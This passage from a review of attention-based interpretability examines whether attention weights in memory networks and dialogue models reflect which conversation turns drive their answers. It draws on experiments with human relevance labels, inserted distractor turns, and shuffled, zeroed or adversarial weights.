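The last of the five tables comes from the concierge service, where people wrote both sides of the conversation. The user has learned that a restaurant is full and asks about the earliest availability. In the first of two hops, the five stored turns get between 0.187 and 0.225 each, nearly an equal split. In the second, the message that the restaurant is full gets 0.410. The model's first choice of reply is "i'm on it", which counts as wrong because the human operator wrote "i'll check". Either reply would suit almost any request, so it isn't obvious that the model needed the history.

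### Stories with labelled sentences

Unlike the booking tables, the tables for the story questions let readers compare attention weights with the dataset's labels for supporting sentences. Sukhbaatar and colleagues print the two side by side for their network, which was trained without the labels. They write that the network learns to focus on the correct supporting sentences. In the four examples in the main part of their paper, it focuses on those sentences, at least by the last hop, and answers all four questions correctly.

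End-To-End Memory Networks has an appendix with an example for every type of question, including some failures. One question asks how to get from the kitchen to the bedroom, and the correct answer is south, then west. In all three hops, the network puts all of its attention weight on the sentence "The hallway is north of the kitchen", and it answers north, then north. The table suggests a plausible explanation, which is that the network stayed on an irrelevant sentence and took its answer from there. A simple test would be to reword that sentence and run the network again.

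In another failure, the network puts all of its weight on the two supporting sentences but wrongly answers a question about whether a triangle is above a square. This is less damaging than it looks, because the story has only those two sentences. The softmax has to divide all of the weight between them, so the weights would agree with the labels whatever the network had learned.

Liu and Perez present a more informative example, in which an ordinary memory network and their gated one attend to the same sentence but give different answers. Fred passes a football to Mary, Mary drops it, and the question is who gave the football. Both networks put nearly all of their last-hop weight on the sentence about the pass (0.93 and 1.00). The gated network correctly answers Fred, and the ordinary one answers Mary. The sentence contains both names, so we can't tell from its weight which one a network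 will give as its answer.

Liu and Perez blame the ordinary network's wrong answer on misleading information from its earlier hops. They may be right, but the gated network puts even more of its first-hop attention on Mary dropping the ball (0.64, compared with 0.40). Their explanation therefore depends on the gates, which average 0.22 in that hop and so let in only part of what the network reads. One could test it by setting the ordinary network's first read to zero and seeing whether its answer changes to Fred.

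The story tables can also leave out much of the attention weight. For a question about whether a suitcase fits inside a chocolate, the five printed sentences receive only 0.21 of the weight in the first hop. Some of the rest may have gone to the empty slots that Sukhbaatar and colleagues use to make all stories the same length. In the later hops, which are the ones that match the labels, the printed weights add up to 1.

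How these researchers chose which networks to report also affects how far the tables generalize. On some tasks, accuracy varied widely with the random numbers used to start training, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the one with the lowest training error. Liu and Perez trained theirs 100 times on the smaller version of the dataset and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. This is a sensible way to get an accurate network, but the printed weights come only from the network that was kept, and the discarded ones may have distributed their attention differently.

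A network can also answer questions about these stories correctly without reasoning as intended. In *MEMO*, Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020) note that the training and test stories share repetitions that a network can exploit to find degenerate solutions. To prevent this, they designed a task in which the network has to connect items it never saw together. They found that existing memory networks struggled when the connection was distant.

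### Are hops steps of reasoning?

When the attention weight moves from one supporting sentence to the next across hops, the columns of a table look like the steps of an argument. More hops often improve accuracy. In one comparison by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the mean error on the story questions fell from 25.8% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three. If each hop handled one fact, the benefit of another hop should depend on how many facts a question requires, but the error rates for individual question types only partly fit this pattern.

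| Type of question | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 62.0% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Three supporting facts | 76.9% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Induction (what colour is Greg?) | 47.4% | 51.3% | 3.5% |
| Giving and receiving (who gave the football?) | 11.0% | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Counting | 15.9% | 25.4% | 17.9% |

The induction questions need three facts, and accuracy on them improves sharply only with the third hop. But a third hop doesn't help with the questions that the dataset labels as having three supporting facts, and accuracy on the questions about giving falls slightly with each extra hop. So the number of hops a network needs isn't simply the number of facts it has to combine.

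The booking tasks raise the same doubt. When the bot has to offer restaurants, a memory network with one hop (a single read of the conversation history) does no better than the baseline without attention, so nearly all of the memory network's advantage appears with the second read. Yet the network still can't sort restaurants by rating, so the second read must add something other than sorting. The accuracy figures show that rereading helps, but they don't show what each read does.

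A three-hop network also reads its memory three times when a question needs only one sentence. When the question is where John is, the network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues gives the sentence that says he travelled to the bathroom attention weights of 0.60, 0.98 and 0.96 on successive hops. The second and third hops look like repetition rather than separate steps of reasoning.

Banino and colleagues built a network that learns when to stop reading. They reasoned that a network that keeps reading the same slot will retrieve nothing new, so theirs compares the attention weights of successive hops. In the booking bot, however, a repeated read still counts towards the score, so a column that looks redundant may help one reply score higher than another.

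A hop's column in an attention table may also matter less than it appears to. Liu and Perez looked at the gates of a three-hop network trained on real conversations between people and a restaurant bot. In the most common pattern, the network read its memory mainly in the first and third hops. The next two most common patterns were reading mainly in the first hop and reading mainly in the last.

The best number of hops also differs between tasks. Bordes and colleagues selected one hop for the first two booking tasks and four for a set of real restaurant conversations, and they suggest that longer and more complex dialogues need more hops. *A Question Answering Approach to Emotion Cause Extraction* (2017) tested up to nine hops in a network that looks for the cause of an emotion in a text. It chose three solely because they performed best. Performance declined with more hops, which the paper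 attributes to overfitting, meaning that the network learned peculiarities of its training texts. In the one example the paper prints, the first two hops both put their largest weight on the word "more".

### Turn weights for customer service

*Paying Attention to Attention* (Freeman, Merriman and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that follows a customer's conversation with an airline's virtual assistant and predicts when to transfer the customer to a person. The representative who takes over would see the customer's turns shaded by attention weight and could find the problem without reading everything. Speed is a good reason to use attention here, because the customer is waiting and methods that rerun the model on altered inputs take longer.

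The shading is no help when all the turns have nearly the same weight. To find out how often this happens, Freeman and colleagues calculate what one can think of as the effective number of turns:

N_eff = 2^H, where H = −Σᵢ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of turn i. N_eff ranges from 1, when one turn has all the weight, to N, when all N turns have equal weights. They call the weights uniform when N − N_eff is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, 20% of their 1,268 transferred conversations count as uniform. But so would weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which they thought plainly wrong, so they lowered the threshold to 0.18. That left 138 conversations, or 10.9%.

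The same formula works for the booking tables. In the Paris example, the effective number of turns, out of twelve, falls from 9.9 in the first hop to 8.4 and then 5.2. In the first hop of the concierge example it is 4.99 out of five, which counts as uniform even by the stricter threshold.

Freeman and colleagues take uniform weights to mean that every turn influenced the classifier equally. This doesn't follow, because turns with equal weights can have very different vectors, and one of them may largely determine the classifier's output.

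Their remedy is a second picture, which shades turns by how the weights changed during the conversation. Three reviewers rated how well each of these pictures highlighted the influential turns in 85 conversations that the network had classified correctly. The average rating was 6 out of 10. The reviewers judged whether they agreed with the shading, so their ratings measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

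In one picture, a customer's question about "live animal embargos" has a fairly dark shade, which may point to a fault. Customers who want a transfer often ask for a live representative, and Freeman and colleagues suspect that the network reacts to the word "live" whatever it refers to. This can be tested by replacing the word and running the network again. For a developer, finding testable suspicions like this may be the most valuable use of attention weights.

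### Choosing which examples to print

A paper can print only a few conversations, and readers seldom learn how the researchers chose them. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models. One in three evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five included a study with users.

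*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that would be preferable under an agreed criterion. The paper is about counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different decision. Its definition is hard to apply to attention tables because researchers have no agreed criterion for which conversation to print, so a reader cannot tell whether they cherry-picked.

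Bordes and colleagues deserve credit for printing tables that count against their model, but their four booking tables seem to cover only one conversation, and each task has 1,000 test conversations. That conversation also involves a city and cuisines familiar to the network. When the names of places and cuisines are new to the network, its accuracy at issuing queries falls to 72.3% of replies, and it completes no conversations. The Paris table doesn't show where the attention weight goes in those cases.

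Averages over a whole test set are better evidence of what a network usually does. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their network to predict the next word of a text and plotted the average weight of each memory position in each of six hops. Some hops concentrated on recent words, others spread their weight over the whole memory, and the two kinds tended to alternate. But a hop that looks broad on average may focus sharply on a different word each time, and the plot doesn't show how much any hop contributed to the predictions.

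*Multi-level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs* (2018) describes analysing attention weights as a useful way to understand how its model draws on memory. It gives one detailed example, a travel conversation in which the model has to produce the number 8.86. Among the stored search results, those for Pittsburgh get the most weight, and within those, a package with a 3.5-star hotel gets the most. The paper also reports the gates, which favour copying over generating from the ordinary vocabulary, and copying from the database over copying from the conversation. Together, the weights and gates are good evidence that the number came from the database.

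The paper then attributes the model's choice of that hotel to the words "3.5", "guest" and "rating", which have high weights in the conversation. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the gates are not evidence for or against it, and the weights alone don't show that the model would have chosen another hotel if the user had left those words out.

Researchers still use heatmaps in this way. *D-MEM* (2026) presents a memory system for AI agents and prints a heatmap of the similarity between each new turn and every stored item. The paper offers this as "mechanistic evidence" for the system's better results on questions that combine several facts. Long bands mark items that remain similar to new turns hundreds of turns later, which suggests that a search could still find them. But similarity is less directly connected to the answer than attention is, since the heatmap could look the same even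 if the model ignored everything it retrieved.

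## Whether the attended turns are the ones people judge relevant

Researchers usually judge whether attention weights are right or wrong by their own sense of which turns matter. A more systematic check is to have other people mark the relevant turns and count how often the weights match their markings. In the dialogue models checked this way before 2020, the match rate was often not far above chance. Some attention heads in recent large language models match people's markings much more often.

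### Five hundred customer-service exchanges

*ReCoSa* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dialogue model of the same name and tested it on Chinese customer-service conversations. The model turns each earlier turn into a vector. Each of six attention heads computes its own weights over these vectors for every word of the reply.

Three doctoral students in computer science read 500 exchanges and marked whether each earlier turn was related to the reply. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.514, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So people agree only moderately about which turns matter.

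Zhang and colleagues compared ReCoSa with two older models, HRAN and WSeq. HRAN computes attention with a recurrent network. WSeq weights each turn by its cosine similarity to the last utterance, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. The last utterance is most similar to itself, so WSeq always ranks it first, and Zhang and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison. The table shows the percentage of each method's highest-weighted turns that the students had marked as related.

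| Method | Top turn | Top three | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity (WSeq) | 35.2 | 24.3 | 21.6 | 17.5 |
| HRAN | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| ReCoSa, worst to best head | 17.3–29.9 | 24.2–26.2 | 23.9–24.7 | 22.0–22.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the turns ReCoSa detects are "highly coherent with human's judgments". This is hard to reconcile with the first column, where plain similarity beats all six heads. They attribute this result to the last utterance being related to the reply in 80% of exchanges, which makes a turn that resembles it a good first choice. They argue that further down the list, similarity misses turns that matter to the reply but don't resemble the last utterance.

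This may well be true, but the figures are also close to chance. The top ten turns for each ReCoSa head include at least 95% of the related turns, so they cover nearly every turn. The last column therefore shows roughly how common related turns are, about 22%. A random pick would be right about that often, and probably more often in short conversations. Two of the six heads do worse than this with their top turn. Over the top three turns, the best head does about four points better.

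The samples also seem to be small. Precision (the share of picks that are related) and recall (the share of related turns that a method finds) count the same hits, so one can infer sample sizes from the printed percentages. For all six ReCoSa heads, the percentages fit 127 conversations with 172 related turns, which means the best head's top pick was right 38 times. WSeq's top-turn figures fit 44 hits in 125 conversations, and HRAN's fit 35 in 153. It's unclear why these totals are so far below 500 or why they differ between methods. With samples this small, neither WSeq's lead on the top turn nor ReCoSa's lead on the top three is strong evidence of a real difference.

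A second comparison measures how far back the attention reaches:

distance = Σᵢ wᵢ (N − i + 1) / (N + 1)

Here wᵢ is the weight of turn i out of N, and a higher value means more weight on early turns. The students' labels give 0.399, ReCoSa gives 0.477 and HRAN gives 0.291. Zhang and colleagues point out that ReCoSa is closer to the human value than HRAN is. But a model that gave every turn the same weight would score 0.5, whatever the length of the conversation. ReCoSa's value is closer to 0.5 than to the students' 0.399, and equal weights would match the students' value slightly better than HRAN does.

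Judges preferred ReCoSa's reply to WSeq's in 34.5% of cases and WSeq's in 8.6%, with ties in the rest. So one model can write better replies than another even though its top-weighted turn matches human judgements of relevance no better.

The labels are also limited because the students judged which turns were related to the human agent's reply, not the model's. In one printed example, the agent explains that the order has already shipped, while ReCoSa generates a reply asking the customer to wait because the service request hasn't been updated. Different turns may matter for these two replies.

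### What set off a sarcastic reply

*The Role of Conversation Context for Sarcasm Detection in Online Interactions* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2017) describes a network trained to recognize sarcastic replies in online discussions. The network reads the reply and the post it answers, and gives each sentence an attention weight. For 85 sarcastic replies, five crowdworkers each picked the sentence or sentences in the earlier post that had provoked the sarcasm. The network's highest-weighted sentence was also the majority's choice 41% of the time.

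The earlier posts had three to seven sentences. If the majority settled on one sentence, a random guess would be right 14% to 33% of the time, depending on the length of the post, so 41% would be better than chance. But the crowdworkers could choose several sentences, and if two sentences in a four-sentence post counted as correct, a random guess would be right half the time. Ghosh and colleagues don't give a chance level, so it's hard to say how good 41% is.

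The network's equations raise a bigger problem. The weight of sentence i in the earlier post is

αᵢ = exp(uᵢ · u_s) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · u_s)

where uᵢ is a vector that the network computes from the earlier post and u_s is a learned vector that is the same for every conversation. The reply doesn't appear in this formula. The network reads it separately and combines the two only at the end, so the same post would get the same weights under any reply. The crowdworkers were answering a different question, namely which sentence provoked this particular reply.

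The crowdworkers could read the reply when choosing relevant sentences, but the network computes its attention over the earlier post without using the reply. In one example, the reply mocks someone for claiming to hold their tongue, and the network gives the most weight to the sentence "And I've held my tongue on this as long as I can". Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the network attends to sentences that fit the reply, but that sentence would have had the most weight whatever the reply said. In another example, the crowdworkers chose a sentence about a man's mother, apparently because the reply mentions mothers, while the network gave more weight to a sentence that begins with "disgusting".

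The network may not have relied much on the earlier post. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 70.2 for sarcastic replies and 69.5 for other replies when an attention network read only the reply. With the earlier post added, the scores were 73.7 and 67.0, so the average hardly changed. Ghosh and colleagues urge care in interpreting the attention weights, because the classifier need not rely on them alone.

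### Adding turns that nobody would call relevant

One can also test the weights without annotators, by inserting irrelevant turns into the conversation. *Evaluating and Improving Context Attention Distribution on Multi-Turn Response Generation* (Xing and Gulla, 2022) did this with technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They added two irrelevant utterances before the user's last one, then divided the average attention on these distractions by the average attention on the real history. A ratio of 0 would mean that the distractions receive no attention, and a ratio of 1 that they receive as much on average as the real history.

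They tested five designs. One attends to individual words and the others to whole turns. The static designs compute the weights once, from the last utterance, and the dynamic ones compute new weights for every word of the reply. Two designs have an extra recurrent layer that summarizes the turns. The random distractions came from other conversations, and the fixed ones in this table were "why should I help you" and "I have my right".

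| Design | Perplexity | Random distractions | Fixed, at the start | Fixed, in the middle | Fixed, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 43.2 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Static | 44.1 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| Static, extra layer | 44.6 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Dynamic | 45.4 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Dynamic, extra layer | 44.7 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

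Random distractions got at least three quarters as much attention as the real history in every design. Some real turns are irrelevant too (the chats include remarks like "Haha sucker"), so even a perfect reader's ratio would not be exactly 0. But most people would surely pay less attention than this to a sentence from someone else's conversation.

In the static designs, position matters more than content. The same two distracting sentences get about a third as much attention as the real history when placed at the start and 1.3 times as much when placed at the end. Xing and Gulla attribute this to the recurrent network, which favours recent turns. They argue that the models still recognize distractions, because a distraction gets less attention than a real turn in a similar place. In the basic static design, this is true at the start but not at the end. On a scale where 100 is an average turn's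 share, a distraction at the start gets 29 and the first real turn gets 48, while a distraction at the end gets 82 and the last real turn before it gets 73.

Perplexity hardly differs between the designs, so it would not reveal these differences in attention. Xing and Gulla take this as a reason to measure attention separately. The similar perplexity could also mean that the models' predictions depend only weakly on how they divide attention over the history.

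Their attempt to improve the weights fits the second reading, because the weights came to look more sensible but the model didn't get better at predicting replies. They inserted distractions during training and penalized attention to them. In the static design with the extra layer, the ratio for random distractions fell to about 0.66, while perplexity went from 44.6 to 44.9. Much of the drop came from inserting the distractions, which brought the ratio down to about 0.70 even without the penalty.

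Researchers can also design a model to produce sensible-looking attention weights. *Local Contextual Attention with Hierarchical Structure for Dialogue Act Recognition* (2020) describes a model that labels what each utterance does, such as asking or agreeing. The paper calls some of the original weights "wrong and uninterpretable", including a strong link between "Hi" and a much later "Okay". The researchers then added a bias towards nearby utterances, in line with the intuition that distant ones seldom depend on each other. The new weights look better partly because the researchers built that intuition into the model.

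### Evidence labels in long chat histories

LongMemEval is a newer set of questions about long chats between a user and an assistant, with labels for the messages that contain the evidence. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to rank these messages. The table gives the percentage of the evidence that each method places in its top ten, for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The first two methods don't use the model's attention, so their scores are the same in both columns.

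| Ranking method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Separate neural retriever (Stella) | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Attention from all heads | 85.3 | 58.2 |
| Attention from selected heads | 91.8 | 88.3 |

This is much better agreement than in the older dialogue models, but it depends heavily on which heads one looks at. In the larger model, attention from all heads identifies less of the evidence than word matching does. The successful heads are a small minority, 16 in the smaller model and 32 in the larger. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used 70 labelled examples to choose the heads that put the most attention on the evidence, then tested them on other questions. These heads' agreement carries over to new questions, but someone looking at a heatmap for an arbitrary head could not expect to see it.

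The method scores each message by the attention it gets with the user's actual question, minus the attention it gets when the question is just "N/A". This removes some of the model's tendency to attend to certain places whatever the user asks.

*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar result with 16 heads of the smaller model. Within a fixed amount of text, these heads found 83.8% of the evidence turns in LongMemEval, compared with 72.5% for word matching and 80.8% for a neural retriever with a second ranking step. The heads processed the question alone and compared it with stored vectors from the history. The experiment therefore shows which turns the heads can find, which may differ from the turns they attend to when the model processes the question and history together.

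Ma and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on these heads. On a separate set of long texts, which the model processed in the ordinary way, disabling the 16 heads lowered its score from 82.5 to 54.4. Disabling random sets of 16 heads from the same layers lowered it to a median of 79.3. Together, the two experiments show that these heads both find labelled evidence and matter to the model's answers, which neither experiment established alone.

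*MMRC* (2025), a benchmark for models that discuss images, measures average attention only on the turns that contain the answer. A high average therefore can't show that the model attends more to the relevant turns than to the others.

### Why agreement doesn't show reliance

All of these comparisons with people's choices measure plausibility. Suppose a customer-service model asks for an order number because the customer opened with "are you there?", having learned that such customers usually need to be asked for it. An accurate heatmap would highlight the greeting, and annotators would mark it wrong. A fake heatmap that copied the annotators' labels would get a perfect score despite having no connection to the model.

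Low agreement is therefore ambiguous, like the odd-looking attention in the booking tables. High agreement is ambiguous too, because people and models can favour the same text for different reasons. Ma and colleagues report that the attention heads they studied mostly attend to places in the history where the question's words appear. A person searching for evidence will often choose the same turn, because the turn that answers a question tends to share words with it.

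The same problem affects comparisons with how people speak. *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022) reports correlations of 0.31 to 0.42 between a dialogue model's attention to a word and how long the speaker takes to say it. The test is based on the idea that speakers stress important words. But long words also take longer to say and are more often names and other content words, so a model could produce these correlations without responding to anything like emphasis.

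### Whether plausible heatmaps help users

Someone might reply that users don't need a causal account of the model. If the highlighted turns are the ones they would have chosen, they have a reason to trust the answer, and if the highlights look odd, they know to be careful. This argument is reasonable and can be tested. If it holds, people who see the highlights should be better at telling when the model is right.

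Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people and a network that identifies birds in photographs. Of the nine groups of participants, five saw maps of the image regions that mattered to the network's predictions, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the predictions. The participants then judged which images the network would get right.

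People who saw the maps did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation. People did better with explanations that used concepts, such as stripes, or described what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. The maps' average usefulness ratings were between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

The paper's title goes well beyond this evidence. The maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, which estimate the importance of image regions, not from learned attention weights over a conversation. Each group also had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, Akula and Zhu chose image classification because earlier work suggested that such maps reflect what matters to the network in that task. If so, even a fairly faithful map may not help people predict a model's mistakes.

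*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), which studied models that answer questions about images, comes closer to testing the argument from plausibility. It found that people expect a right answer when the attention falls on the relevant part of the image, as the argument assumes. But attention maps didn't help them predict whether the model would succeed, since they were right 56.9% of the time with the maps and 57.2% without.

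Heatmaps over text can also make people trust a model without good reason. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to spot deceptive texts with a model's help. Highlighting words made them more willing to accept its predictions, even when the words were chosen at random, though the effect was then smaller. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) likewise found that faulty explanations of an image model didn't significantly reduce people's trust in it. None of these experiments used dialogue, so a heatmap over conversation turns might do better, but its defenders would need evidence that it does.

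Agreement with people is the right measure when the user, like the airline representative who takes over a conversation from a virtual assistant, only wants to find the important turns quickly. For that purpose, the highlights don't have to come from the model's attention. In the ReCoSa comparison, the turn most similar to the last utterance was related to the reply more often than any attention head's top turn, though the best heads did slightly better further down the ranking. A company could use similarity to shade the most relevant turn in a transcript without claiming to explain the model.

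## What happens to the answer when the attention weights are changed

Giving the model different attention weights and checking whether its answer changes is a more direct test than the comparisons with people's judgements, which leave the model unchanged. Several research groups ran such tests in 2019, mostly on text classifiers that read their input once, and drew opposite conclusions from fairly similar results.

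### Comparing and shuffling the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, tweets, news articles, hospital notes, sentence pairs, and questions about texts. Their main network encodes the text with a bidirectional recurrent encoder, applies softmax attention once to the resulting word vectors, and passes the weighted sum to an output layer.

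The leave-one-out score measures a word's importance by how much the output changes when the word is removed. The gradient measures it by the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes very slightly. The gradient is computed with the attention weights held fixed, so it measures the word's effect at the level of attention shown in the heatmap.

They then compared each ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. On most of the classification tasks, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.35 to 0.47, so the rankings agreed on roughly 70% of pairs. On sports newsgroup posts it averaged only about 0.1. For a simpler network, which processes each word separately before the attention step, the averages on the same tasks were between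 0.53 and 0.81.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors as they were, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, but the median change in the predicted probability was only 0.006. They found many such texts. The main exception was a set of notes on patients with diabetes, where shuffling changed the prediction a good deal. They suspect that a few words in those notes almost determine the diagnosis.

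Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost the same (within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed negative. They argue that these two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

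### The story questions

The experiment most similar to a dialogue memory used the same set of story questions as Sukhbaatar and colleagues. The question serves as the query, as the latest utterance does for the booking bot. But the weights apply to single words rather than sentences, and the network reads the story only once. The table's last three columns give the average τ between attention and each named measure.

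| Supporting facts needed | Accuracy, recurrent network | Gradient, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Two | 48% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Three | 62% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

For the recurrent network, attention and leave-one-out scores agree less here than on most of the classification tasks. A τ of 0.11 means that they order only about 56% of word pairs the same way. Much of the disagreement may concern words such as "to" and "the", whose order is unimportant. Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words could add noise, but argue that noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On nearly all of their datasets, those two measures agreed better with each other than with attention.

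The simpler network's high figures are encouraging for the booking bot, which also encodes each turn separately. That network's attention weights may be a better guide to its answers, but it got many questions wrong and was much less accurate than the recurrent network.

One adversarial example uses a story with two sentences, "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden", and asks where Sandra is. The trained network puts most of its attention weight on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. When the adversarial search moves that weight to "garden" in John's sentence, the output changes by 0.003. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes this as shifting the focus to a word irrelevant to the question.

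John's location is irrelevant to the question, but the word for it, "garden", is also the right answer. Two slots that both hold "garden" probably have value vectors that match the candidate answer about equally well, so moving weight from one to the other should hardly change the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar objection to the question-answering examples in general, where the search tends to pick another word of the same type as the answer. A story in which John went to the kitchen would have been a much better test.

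### Setting the largest weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights less drastically. They set the largest weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they summed to 1 again, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

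Some of Serrano and Smith's classifiers have two levels of attention, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. The researchers changed only the upper level, which resembles attention over the turns of a conversation. The classifiers assigned a topic to a question or a rating to a review, choosing from five or ten labels. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each change altered in networks with recurrent encoders.

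| Dataset | Average sentences per text | Removing the top sentence | Removing a random sentence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 6.2 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 89.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 16.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 84.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 4.3 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 7.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 87.7 |

The weights carry some information. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision two to five times as often as removing a random one, and when the random sentence had the larger effect on the output, its weight was usually almost as high. But in at least 85% of cases, removing the sentence that a heatmap would mark most strongly did not change the decision. Serrano and Smith were surprised by this because there are so few sentences to choose from.

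One proposed explanation for why removing a heavily weighted sentence can make little difference is that the evidence for a label is often spread over several sentences. The deletion formula for a model with one hop supports this explanation. If every sentence of a review is about equally enthusiastic, each favours the chosen label about as much as the whole review does, so removing any one of them makes little difference, however large its weight.

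Serrano and Smith also ranked items in different ways and removed them in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight was often slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone.

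These rankings correspond closely to the parts of the booking bot's score. The classifiers' output layer is linear, so the gradient for a sentence is proportional to the match, which is how strongly the sentence's vector favours the chosen label over the alternatives. The product of gradient and weight corresponds to a slot's term in the score. The match alone was a better guide than the weight alone for choosing which groups of items to remove.

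Attention did better at identifying single items. In 14 of 24 networks, removing the item with the largest weight changed the decision more often than removing the item with the largest gradient. Removing the item with the largest product of weight and gradient changed it more often than either. A heatmap is therefore somewhat more reliable for picking out one turn than for ranking all of them.

In networks without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. A recurrent encoder spreads information from each word to its neighbours, so removing one word's vector leaves much of that information in place. The booking bot has no encoder across turns, so it should behave more like the networks in which attention ranked items well.

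Counting changed decisions would be harder for a dialogue model. Serrano and Smith warn that when a model has very many possible outputs, almost any change to the attention weights might alter the decision. A bot with 4,212 candidate replies could switch between two near-identical sentences, and that would count the same as switching to a different restaurant.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results and responded to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights. They tested only the tasks with two possible labels, leaving out the story questions. Each of their four tests adds something they thought the first paper lacked.

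The first test checks whether a task needs attention at all by retraining the recurrent network with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so unsurprisingly, shuffling the weights there changes little. They dropped both datasets, writing that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it." The booking task that a baseline solves without attention would presumably fail this test too.

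How much a model's performance depends on its attention weights varies greatly with the kind of task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that using equal weights in both training and testing lowered performance by an average of 0.1% on tasks with a single text. The average drop was 49.5% on tasks with a pair of texts, which included the story questions, and 51.2% on text generation. Dialogue is much more like these last two kinds of task, since a model has to pick out the parts of the history that are relevant to the latest utterance. The results on film reviews may therefore underestimate how much attention matters in a dialogue model. Still, even if a network needs its attention weights, their size may not be a good measure of each turn's influence.

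The second test provides a baseline for how different two sets of weights must be before the difference is remarkable. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights stayed fairly similar for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, even though nobody had tried to change them. A large gap between the original and adversarial weights is therefore less remarkable for those patients.

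For the third test, they gave the recurrent network's weights for each text to a simpler model that processes every word separately. The simpler model did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself (on the diabetes notes, F1 was 0.753 against 0.699), and the gain over equal weights was larger. Arbitrary weights shouldn't have helped.

The fourth test replaces the search for adversarial weights with training. Jain and Wallace had looked for new weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second network to make the same predictions as the first while computing different weights. Its training loss for each text was

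TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how much the two networks' predictions differ, and the second measures how much their attention weights differ. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. The table gives F1 for λ = 0.001, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights in brackets. The last two columns show how well the simpler model did when given each network's weights.

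| Dataset | Ordinary network | Equal weights | Adversarial network | Simpler model, ordinary weights | Simpler model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 (0.65) | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 (0.58) | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 (0.62) | 0.824 | 0.592 |
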